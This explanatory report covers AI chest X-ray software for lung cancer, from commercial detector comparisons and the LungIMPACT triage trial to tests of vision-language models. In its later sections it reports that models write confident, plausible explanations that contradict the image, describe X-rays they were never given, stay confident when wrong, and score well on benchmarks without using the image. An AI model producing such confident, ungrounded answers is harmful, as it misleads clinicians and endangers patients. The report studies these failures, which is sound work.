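The least sensitive product caught 15 of the 72 visible cancers and the most sensitive caught 56. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists' reports, with the excess ranging from 10 to 2,039. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* estimates that if every extra false alarm led to a CT scan, the added cost for these patients would be between £1,200 and £244,000 depending on the product, or roughly £120 a scan.

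The products also tended to flag different people. AuntMinnie reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.24, a measure of agreement among several raters on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from the products' different thresholds, since a product that flags two patients in five can't fully agree with one that flags two in a hundred.

Every product received the same images, so differences between patients cannot explain the variation in results. In *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, Hall (2026) quotes Maiter's team attributing the pattern to the models rather than to the rarity of the disease, because it was much the same in the whole group as among the 72 patients with visible cancer.

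The threshold and the quality of the network each explain part of the gap. The AUC partly separates the two, because it does not depend on where the company sets the threshold. Among the six products with a continuous score, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, and 9 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, so some networks were better than others at telling cancer from everything else. But an AUC of 0.80 is mediocre, while a sensitivity of 20.8% is very poor, which suggests that the choice of threshold matters too. When the researchers used tumours in the radiologists' reports as the reference instead of confirmed cancer, the AUCs ranged only from 0.81 to 0.88, and 4 of the 15 pairs differed significantly. A hospital that checked products only against its own radiologists' reports could therefore conclude that they were more alike than they are.

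It is still unclear why some networks rank patients better than others. RT Medical suggests that networks trained mostly on advanced tumours miss early ones. This is plausible, but the Sheffield comparison did not test it. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp of Radboud University Medical Centre argue that explaining the differences is as important as measuring them.

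### One product, patient by patient

A product's effect on a hospital's workload is easier to picture from counts than from percentages, and a complete set of counts exists for an eighth product, Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, from the same hospital and months. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) ran it on 5,722 X-rays, 92 of them from patients whom the lung cancer team diagnosed with cancer. This time the count includes cancers that the X-ray did not show. The researchers treated a mark in the wrong spot as a miss.

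| | Samsung's software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 56 | 61 |
| Cancers missed | 36 | 31 |
| False alarms | 943 | 110 |
| CT scans if every positive went straight to CT | 999 | 171 |
| CT scans per cancer found | about 18 | about 3 |

Following the software instead of the reports would have meant 828 more CT scans and five fewer cancers found. Each needless scan exposes a patient to radiation, probably causes them a few days of anxiety, and takes a slot that someone else needed.

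About 70% of the false alarms involved normal anatomy, such as the end of the first rib, which radiologists easily dismiss. The developers had trained the software on nodules, which by definition measure less than 30 mm, but roughly 14 of the 22 visible cancers in the researchers' analysis of misses were masses, which are larger. Software that can find small tumours can therefore miss bigger ones, which a buyer might not expect.

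By sensitivity and false positives per image, the software did about as well in Sheffield as its developers had reported. Its sensitivity was 60.9%, with 0.18 false positives per image. In the developers' own tests on images from South Korea, Germany and the United States, sensitivity ranged from 51.1% to 79.1%, with 0.10 to 0.30 false positives per image. Maiter and Hocking's team nevertheless describe the Sheffield results as considerable underperformance and suspect that the training data is the cause. The training X-rays came from a single South Korean centre, a fifth of them showed cancerous nodules, and none showed other lung diseases. These are real distribution shifts, but they may not have reduced performance much.

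The software's PPV was low in Sheffield because cancer was rare there. In the developers' tests, 75% of the X-rays showed cancer. By the PPV formula, the software would have a PPV of about 92% in such a sample if its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in Sheffield, where its PPV was 5.6%. When cancer is this rare, only a very high specificity keeps false alarms down, so even a more sensitive detector can have a low PPV. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, tested a product from Lunit, a South Korean company that employed some of the researchers, on participants in a US lung screening trial. It caught 94% of the cancers with a specificity of 83%, but its PPV was 3%.

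### More tumours than the radiologists reported

In the 2026 comparison, three of the seven products found more of the visible tumours than radiologists had reported, and four found fewer. The most sensitive product found 56, while radiologists had reported 43. Finding 13 more cancers among 5,235 people is a substantial gain if the additional false alarms are acceptable.

How impressive it is depends on what counts as a detection in a radiologist's report. The figure of 43 counts only reports that named a tumour, but a radiologist can also prompt further investigation by noting a partly collapsed lung or advising an urgent CT. In the 2023 test, Maiter and colleagues counted any suspicious abnormality in the reports, and by that measure the radiologists caught 80% of the 75 visible cancers. The two studies drew on the same hospital and the same eight months, so most of the patients are very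 probably the same people. None of the seven products did better than 80%. This comparison may be unfair to the products, however, since some also marked cancers under another name. Counting tumour labels also doesn't measure whether anyone orders the next scan, which is what matters for the patient.

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, describes a comparison of seven products, including four from the Sheffield makers, with 17 radiologists on 386 patients, of whom 144 (37%) had a nodule. Four of the seven products did better than the radiologists' average. This is good evidence that some of these networks detect nodules well, but it gives little indication of how many healthy people they would flag among a GP's patients. Flagging healthy people was the main weakness in Sheffield.

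### What a CE mark certifies

All seven products carried the CE mark, which a company needs to sell a medical device in the European Union. According to Hall, only qXR also had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The CE mark applies to one device and the purpose its maker has declared. It does not guarantee a common standard of accuracy or involve comparing devices on the same patients. Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* that the EU's medical device regulation does not specifically require external validation before a company puts an algorithm on the market.

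The products also differ in their declared purposes. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, distinguishes in *Information about the technologies* between software that sorts images by urgency and software that detects or diagnoses an abnormality. The chest X-ray products it lists span two risk classes. A company that wants its product to put urgent X-rays first may choose a low threshold, because a false alarm only moves a healthy person up the queue. If a hospital uses the same product to send people straight to CT, each false alarm leads to a CT scan. Maiter's team likewise conclude in Hall's article that direct referral to CT requires high specificity and PPV, while sorting the queue or supporting a radiologist requires high sensitivity.

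NICE's *Diagnostics assessment report* found no eligible studies of such software in its intended use, which is to help clinicians read the X-rays of people whom GPs have referred with suspected lung cancer. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* nonetheless calls the technology proven and promises it by 2029 to every NHS trust in England, half of which already have it.

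### Earlier tests in Denmark and Catalonia

The Sheffield results were unsurprising given earlier research. In September 2023, Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen and colleagues published a comparison of four commercial products with radiologists on the X-rays of about 2,000 Danish patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI* reports that the radiologists did better and that the products performed poorly on complex cases. Plesner's team thought the software's main handicap might be its inability to use a patient's history or earlier images. Radiologists routinely use both. In the 2023 Sheffield test, 58.5% of their reports mentioned a comparison with earlier imaging.

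The Danish team also found that the products, like radiologists, were weaker on subtle findings. In comments quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, the team advised that hospitals should know how common and how severe disease is among their own patients, and may have to change a product's threshold after installing it. Plesner told Imaging Technology News that the software was good at identifying normal X-rays and could give radiologists a second look, but should not make diagnoses alone.

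In 2022, Miró Catalina and colleagues tested ChestEye, later one of the seven Sheffield products, at a primary care centre in Catalonia. They compared its findings with a radiologist's on 278 X-rays. Averaged over the findings, its accuracy was 95% and its specificity 98%, but its sensitivity was only 48%, meaning that it missed about half of what it was supposed to find.

The enlarged aorta, a widening of the body's main artery, shows how both can be true. The radiologist reported it in 14 patients. ChestEye reported it in only one of them and in none of the other 264 patients. It was therefore right about 265 of 278 patients, an accuracy of 95%, despite missing 13 of the 14 cases. A program that never reported an enlarged aorta would have been right about 264 patients, which also rounds to 95%. When a finding is rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a program is right about patients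 who don't have it.

For nodules, by contrast, ChestEye reported too many. It reported them in 37 patients, and the radiologist reported them in three others. In at least one image, the software marked the patient's areolae as nodules. Its accuracy for nodules was still 86%.

This study was small, and computer problems had cut its sample from 471 patients to 278. Three nodules are far too few to estimate sensitivity. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a larger test of the same product on 1,470 patients outside Catalonia, also found a gap between accuracy and sensitivity. ChestEye detected 36 of 65 nodules, a sensitivity of 55%, while its accuracy for nodules was 94%. For an enlarged heart, its sensitivity was 25% and its accuracy was 93%.

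### Software alone and software with a reader

Maiter's team tested the seven products alone, but companies sell them and the NHS uses them as aids to a clinician, who makes the final decision. A radiologist can ignore a mark the software puts on the end of a rib, so the false alarms in the tables are an upper limit on needless scans. It is hard to say how far below that limit a hospital would end up. Maiter's team warn that even experienced radiologists may hesitate to overrule the software, out of misplaced trust in it or fear of blame if it turns out to be right.

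The study also used images from only one hospital and one radiography system, so a product that suits that system might lose its lead elsewhere. With only 72 visible cancers, detecting one more or one fewer changes a product's sensitivity by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers did not measure how well the products located each tumour, so some cancers may have counted as detected even though the mark was poorly placed. The results apply only to the software versions tested, such as qXR 4.1, which the companies will keep replacing.

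Evidence on assisted use has begun to appear. Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) describes a project in which software analysed 494,688 chest X-rays at 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, and radiologists checked the images it flagged. They sent 4,288 patients for further tests, fewer than one in a hundred. Doctors confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers, and another 245 suspicious cases were still open. Of the 189 cancer patients whose age was known, 45.5% were under 55 or at least 75, outside the age range of the usual screening programmes.

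About one in twenty of the patients sent for tests had a confirmed cancer, close to the PPV of Samsung's software in Sheffield. But the radiologists had kept the number of people sent for tests low, and a hospital may well accept twenty investigations to find one hidden cancer. The project had no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 209 tumours the doctors would have found anyway. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised NHS trial, had a control group and tested whether prioritising flagged X-rays shortens the wait for a CT scan and a diagnosis.

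## A randomised trial of AI sorting of chest X-rays in the NHS

The LungIMPACT trial dealt with the queue of X-rays waiting for a report. Hospitals in England take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, most of them normal, and a patient with cancer may wait behind many healthy people before anyone looks at their X-ray. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* cites record NHS spending of £276 million on outsourcing and temporary staff to keep up with the demand for reports.

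### How the trial worked

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes a trial at five NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals in England) from July 2023 to December 2024. The trusts varied in size and location, but Leicester supplied 54% of the X-rays. All the patients were adults whose GPs or other primary care staff had requested the X-ray. The trial used qXR 4.0 throughout, a slightly earlier version of one of the seven products compared in Sheffield.

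The researchers randomised days rather than patients. On about half the weekdays at each site, the software sent a notification to the reading list for every X-ray it classed as abnormal, so that a radiologist or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer trained to interpret images) could read it immediately. On the other days, X-rays waited in the usual order. Randomising whole days spreads staff shortages and busy periods across the two groups by chance.

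In both groups, readers could see the software's marks on the image. The trial therefore compared a sorted queue with an unsorted one, and had no group in which people read X-rays without AI.

The trial's two primary outcomes were the time from X-ray to CT scan and the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. According to ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the researchers registered the trial in March 2023, before it began. They calculated that they needed 265 cancers in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a 10-day reduction in the time to diagnosis. After exclusions for data problems and failed randomisation, they analysed 93,326 of 97,731 X-rays, 45,987 from days with sorting and 47,339 from days without. These came from 86,945 people, of whom 269 in the sorting group and 289 in the group without sorting had a lung cancer diagnosis.

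### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

The table shows median times from the X-ray to each later step. The ratio compares geometric means, an average that a few very long waits do not dominate. A ratio of 0.97 means the typical time was 3% shorter with sorting. A confidence interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

| Time from X-ray to | Without sorting | With sorting | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
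|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Any later CT | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The median wait for a CT is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it covers 13,347 people, many of whom had the scan for reasons unrelated to the X-ray. The diagnosis figures cover only the 558 people with lung cancer.

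AI sorting produced reports about 13 hours sooner but had no significant effect on any later step. Cancers were at similar stages in the two groups. The researchers concluded that hospitals using AI on X-rays requested by UK primary care should not use it to sort the reading list.

The trial was large enough to rule out a big benefit but not a small one. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or very roughly from eight days sooner to seven days later. The true uncertainty may be slightly greater, because the researchers randomised days but analysed patients as if they had randomised each one separately.

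Sorting may have slightly increased the number of early CT scans. With sorting, 1,452 of 42,833 people (3.4%) had a CT within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) without it. The table doesn't show this difference because its row for these early scans compares only how long those people waited. The researchers report no test of the difference, which could also come from the mix of hospitals and days in each group. Even if sorting did lead to more early scans, it did not measurably speed up diagnosis.

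### Where the time goes

*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that qXR can assess an X-ray within 30 seconds, when the patient may still be in the building. Without sorting, the image waits about two days for a report. If the report suggests possible cancer, someone has to tell the patient and arrange a CT. After the CT, the patient has a clinic appointment and usually more tests, such as a biopsy, and specialists meet to agree on the diagnosis.

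For cancer patients whose X-rays were classed as abnormal by both the software and the reader, the median time was 8 days to CT and 38 days to diagnosis, so roughly a month of the wait came after the CT. The 13 hours that sorting saved are about 1% of the 46-day wait for a diagnosis. Even if patients had been diagnosed a full 13 hours sooner, the trial could not have detected the difference. The saving was probably larger for flagged X-rays than for X-rays in general, but those patients still had to wait for a CT. Having the report ready on Wednesday evening instead of Thursday morning does not bring the CT forward if the next free appointment is on Monday.

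Under England's guideline for lung cancer care, patients should have a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day CT, 88 with sorting and 84 without. Within 72 hours, 241 patients with sorting and 236 without had had one. In *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a statement from UCLH BRC, a research centre at one of the trial hospitals, lead researcher Nick Woznitza says the bottleneck is everything that happens after the X-ray is reported, not the reporting itself.

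An earlier trial without AI suggests that immediate reporting and same-day CT might shorten the wait. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions at Homerton University Hospital in London. In one group, radiographers were to report each X-ray before the patient left and offer a same-day CT to anyone with a suspicious image. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days in this group and 63 days with standard reporting.

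Patients who were still in the hospital could go straight to CT, as 15 of those with cancer did. This is a more likely explanation for the difference than faster reading, because standard reports at Homerton took a median of only one hour. The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial included only 49 lung cancers at a single hospital.

The LungIMPACT researchers did not require an immediate review on sorting days, because that would have tested a new pathway as well as the AI. Staff in either group could still arrange a same-day CT if they noticed something suspicious. The trial therefore provides clear evidence about sorting alone, but does not show what would happen if a hospital also kept CT appointments free for flagged patients.

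The software classed the X-rays of 503 of the 558 cancer patients as abnormal, so about nine in ten could have benefited from sorting. An "abnormal" result could be for any finding, so the software did not necessarily detect 503 tumours, but the trial's result is not evidence that it was bad at detecting cancer. Even when the software's output matches the diagnosis, patients benefit only if it leads to something useful, such as an earlier CT, a tumour caught at an earlier stage or a longer life. In LungIMPACT, the shortfall arose in the procedure around the model and can be explained without a distribution shift.

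### When the software and the report disagreed

The researchers also compared the software's findings with the radiology report for every X-ray in both groups. The two differed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers then reviewed most of these. According to the published summary, the reviewers found something that needed follow-up in 6,750 cases (23.9%).

This number appears too high. The reviewers looked at only 26,505 of the 28,261 disputed X-rays, because the researchers had capped the number of reviews for less serious findings. They recommended no action for 21,511 and some action for 4,994, or 18.8% of those they reviewed. Subtracting 21,511 from the full 28,261 gives 6,750, so the published figure seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

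Most of the 4,994 were incidental findings for a GP to follow up (3,077). Another 672 were suspected lung cancers, and 559 were nodules that needed a CT.

The software and the reader could agree on an actionable finding but disagree about something else on the same X-ray, so an actionable finding does not mean that the software was right and the reader wrong. The software looked for 29 findings, and a difference on any of them could make an X-ray disputed. If both pointed out a tumour but only the software marked the heart as enlarged, the tumour would still count as an actionable finding on a disputed X-ray. This must have been common, because doctors later confirmed lung cancer in 232 of the 672 suspected cases, but only 75 cancer patients in the whole trial had an X-ray that one of the two called normal and the other called abnormal.

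The software was often wrong on the disputed X-rays. Reviewers upheld about a third of its positive findings (13,975 of 42,108) and identified 5,777 abnormalities that it had missed. Nobody reviewed the X-rays on which the software agreed with the report, so these figures do not measure its overall accuracy. Readers said they could dismiss most of the false findings quickly.

The comparison also cannot measure how much the software helped, because readers could see its marks before they wrote their reports. If a mark drew a reader's attention to a tumour they would otherwise have missed, the case counts as agreement. The review was another opinion on the same image, not a definitive diagnosis. Doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers among the cases where reviewers had recommended no action, though some of those tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray.

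For 53 patients with cancer, the software classed the X-ray as abnormal but the reader classed it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both classed the X-ray as abnormal. Following the software might have led to an earlier diagnosis for some of them, but the 68-day difference is not an estimate of the time saved, because the software may have marked something other than the tumour, and a faint tumour may take longer to diagnose anyway. The researchers know of only a few definite errors by readers and want a detailed study of these cases. Acting on every X-ray that only the software classed as abnormal would also mean more CT scans for people without cancer.

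### Why hospitals keep using the software

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that the AI Diagnostic Fund, which supports chest AI across 12 groups of NHS hospitals, launched in July 2023. The LungIMPACT trial began the same month, so the NHS committed money before it had the results. NICE's *Artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2024) called for more research on such software for patients referred from primary care.

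Kettering and Northampton general hospitals have used AI on chest X-rays since November 2024. *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!*, an article in the Indian Telugu-language newspaper Sakshi, reports that the software has helped staff examine 62,661 X-rays and that clinicians still check every one. NDTV reports that the Kettering trust uses the software because it helps clinicians feel more confident in their judgement, lets them look at the most urgent scans first, and allows some patients to have an X-ray and a CT in one visit instead of days apart.

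The number of X-rays processed shows how much the hospitals use the software but not whether patients benefit. To judge that, we would need to know how many cancers doctors diagnosed earlier because of it and how many people had unnecessary scans. The claim about single visits is easier to check, and other evidence gives little reason to credit sorting for them. Same-day CT scans were about as common in LungIMPACT with sorting as without it, and Homerton offered them without AI. If Kettering has also reorganised its CT appointments, that change could explain the faster scans.

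A similar problem affects the UK government's claim that over 4 million patients have received a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear. If half of England's trusts take about half of its 7 million chest X-rays a year, they would reach 4 million in little more than a year. The figure may therefore just be the number of people whose X-rays went through the software.

The government also says that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". Quinn reports in *AI rollout in NHS to increase* that these figures come from 25 trusts. It is unclear from the wording whether both figures refer to equally complex cases. Even if they do, they measure how quickly radiologists analyse scans, and faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses in LungIMPACT.

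Before-and-after comparisons of hospitals that adopt AI are also hard to interpret, because hospitals often change other things at the same time. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025), a Scottish assessment, includes a 12-month evaluation in NHS Grampian. The LungIMPACT researchers point out that the mean time to treatment there fell from 58 to 51 days, but that the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through the pathway. The cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray.

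Sorting may be more useful where the queue for reports is much longer than in the trial. North East London Health & Care Partnership says local hospitals aim to use AI to cut the wait for results from three weeks to three days when an X-ray has significant findings. If they meet this target, they would save 18 days, compared with 13 hours in the trial. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the five LungIMPACT sites, who also thought the value of sorting depended on local workload.

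The same software can also assist the person reading the X-ray, which is a separate use from sorting, but public accounts often confuse the two. Mondaq's *AI-assisted Lung Cancer Diagnosis To Be Rolled Out Across NHS By 2029* calls the tool at the Royal Surrey trust a "second pair of eyes" but says the aim is to have suspicious X-rays reviewed sooner. A second pair of eyes could help even if no X-ray is read sooner, by pointing out a tumour that the reader would have missed. A consultant radiologist interviewed by Stavropoulou and colleagues valued this help because a phone call in the middle of a case can make a reader overlook something. Other staff worried that the software would lead to more CT referrals.

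LungIMPACT cannot show whether AI assistance helps readers, because readers in both groups had it. The researchers suggest that comparing AI with no AI would probably not show a meaningful difference in the time to CT, but they did not test this. A direct test would randomise whether readers see the software's marks, then count the cancers they report and the CT scans they request.

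## General-purpose vision-language models reading chest X-rays

Unlike the products in Sheffield and in LungIMPACT, which score or mark a fixed set of findings, a vision-language model writes text. Its image encoder turns the X-ray into numbers, and a language model combines them with the user's question or instruction and writes an answer word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini work this way, as do research systems built for radiology. The same model can draft a full report or answer a question its developers never planned for.

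This flexibility makes the output harder to check. A classifier's scores show which results are borderline, and a hospital can lower the threshold if the software misses too much. A written report has no such threshold to adjust, and if it doesn't mention a nodule, the reader cannot tell whether the model ruled one out or never checked for one. The language model has also learned from a great deal of medical writing, so it can produce a plausible answer whether or not the image supports it.

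### Fluent denials of a collapsed lung

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested five open models on yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the NIH collection and asked for a brief explanation of each answer. On 432 X-rays labelled as showing a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" every time. On one of these images, Qwen described the clear space a pneumothorax would leave between the lung and the chest wall, then wrote that it was not present. HuatuoGPT wrote that the lungs were well expanded and that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. A clinician reading these explanations would reasonably assume that the software had checked for each sign.

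On the same 432 images, MedGemma-4B found 38% of the cases and Lingshu-7B found 67%. HuatuoGPT and Lingshu are both versions of Qwen, a general-purpose model, with further training on medical data. That training improved detection in one but not the other. MedGemma is Google's medical model for software developers. None of these research and developer models is cleared as a medical device.

The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for these failures. Qwen's detection rate stayed at zero with four different wordings of the question. On a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, both models again found none of 432, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the 432 NIH cases. Yet a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the models' internal numbers could detect pneumothorax to some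 extent, so the models contained some of the information, but their answers didn't reflect it.

The zeros apply only to these models, and later releases need their own tests. MedGemma's detection rate, for example, rose from 38% to 57% in a larger version. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested three consumer models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2) on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. All three had high specificity and low sensitivity, so a positive answer from such a model may justify reading the X-ray sooner, but a negative answer cannot rule out a pneumothorax.

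### Six models and 247 X-rays

In August 2026, Mizuho Nishio of Kobe University and colleagues published a test in which the instructions did not name the finding. They used 247 X-rays from a Japanese collection, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. The article's main text and the abstract of *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* both give 154 X-rays with a single nodule and 93 with none. The article's opening summary mistakenly states that all 247 contained nodules. CT scans had confirmed the nodules, which averaged 17.3 mm in size.

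The researchers asked five of the six models to write a "concise report" and gave the sixth, CheXpert Plus, only the image. Two radiologists then read each output and agreed on whether it reported a nodule. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026), a summary from a Zurich laboratory that took part, adds that the researchers did not train the models further or optimise the prompts. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

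| Model | Kind of system | Nodules found, of 154 | False alarms, of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | Radiology research system | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | Radiology research system | 17 (11.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | General-purpose open model | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Consumer and developer product | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4b-it | Medical model for developers | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
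| CheXpert Plus | Radiology research system | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported a nodule slightly more often in patients without one than in patients with one. Its reports therefore gave practically no information about who had a nodule. Reports from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-VL and CheXpert Plus were no more informative. Only RadVLM and MedGemma produced no false positives, so their few positive reports were useful, but RadVLM missed 89% of the nodules and MedGemma missed 95%.

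LLaVA-Rad may have gotten this result because it makes little use of the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) cites companion research in which the model's answers matched its text-only answers 99.1% of the time.

The instruction may also explain some of the misses, because it included no question about nodules. In the pneumothorax audit, which included a direct question about them, MedGemma-4B found 43% of the nodules, although on different X-rays. A direct question can also raise false alarms. When HuatuoGPT had to answer in a single word, its sensitivity for nodules rose from under 1% to 79%, but its false alarm rate rose by about as much. The change in wording acted like a lower threshold for reporting a nodule, and the model became no better at telling X-rays with nodules from those without.

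Nishio's team did not test human readers or dedicated nodule software on the same images, so their figures don't show how far the models fall short of either. The models detected obvious nodules better than subtle ones, so a collection with a different mix of the two would give different percentages.

### Consumer models of 2026

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to the consumer models people use now. RadLE 2.0, a test from Ashoka University in India, included several recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that each of 16 models answered 200 radiology cases and rated its confidence in each answer. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

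Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the older Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The researchers thought several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

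The test covered radiology in general, so it does not show how well these models read chest X-rays. Given its results, though, the newest chatbots may not do as badly as the six in the nodule study. None of the chatbots is a cleared device for reading X-rays.

### Removing the image

A high score on questions about X-rays does not prove that a model used the X-rays. One way to check is to remove the images and see how much of the score remains. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy.

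That percentage can mislead because it includes correct guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and 50% without it, the score expected from guessing. It has kept 62.5% of its score, although its entire improvement over chance came from the image. Asadi and colleagues also stress that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On one of the six sets, made up entirely of yes-or-no radiology questions, this would be true of almost any model, because guessing gives 50% and leaves at most 50 points to gain.

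Researchers trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored all the frontier models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it couldn't see the images, it must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options. The flaw is in the benchmark, so a newer model's score on the same questions would be just as hard to interpret.

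The researchers also sent models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no X-ray attached. Across 20 medical and non-medical subjects, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. If an upload failed in a hospital, a model could therefore write a normal-looking report about an X-ray it never received. This behaviour depends on the model and the prompt. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that, without the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present.

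### Replacing the image with another patient's X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues also found that removing or blanking out the image can give misleading results. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their score then depended only on how many questions had "no" as the right answer. The pneumothorax audit had the same problem with a plain grey image, to which all five of its models answered "no".

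A better test still gives the model an X-ray, but one from a different patient. Suppose the model correctly answers that a patient has pneumonia. When the researchers substitute another patient's X-ray, the answer should stay the same if that patient also has pneumonia and change if not.

The researchers ran this test on models that answered up to 2,548 yes-or-no questions. All are open-weight models or research systems, and none is a cleared device. The table leaves out a second text-only model, which scored lower than the first.

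| Model | Accuracy on original images | Correct answers kept, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (general-purpose) | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (general-purpose) | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B (general-purpose) | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
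| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image classifier, no text) | 72.2%* | 82.3% | 59.5% |

*On the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the only kind it can answer.

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The other three vision-language models used the X-ray, but each kept about half of its correct answers after the swap made them wrong. Of the four systems that used the X-ray, the plain classifier did best on both swaps, which suggests that being able to write did not make the models better at detecting findings.

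The text-only model beat two models that received the images. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any vision-language model that used the X-ray, because it nearly always answered "yes". Comparisons with doctors can go wrong in the same way. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding in question, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On a balanced set of 200, two of those radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The rankings differ because of how the researchers chose the cases, and a future model could top a test made up only of positive cases just as easily.

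Even the swap test can't show that a model recognised the disease, because the two patients may also differ in other ways. If only one has a chest drain, for example, a model could change its answer correctly by detecting the drain instead of the disease.

### Heatmaps and covered regions

Some researchers have therefore examined which part of the X-ray a model relies on. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* covers a study accepted for the 2026 MICCAI medical imaging conference. A team at IIIT Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four research and developer models, MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, with the regions that radiologists had marked. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the heatmaps for typical cases were no more accurate than simple templates of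 where each disease usually appears. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma clearly followed the individual image only in unusual cases.

The heatmaps became less accurate when the team removed information about the diagnosis, which suggests that the models partly used the diagnosis to place the highlights. The models still received the X-ray, so this did not test how they respond when the image is missing.

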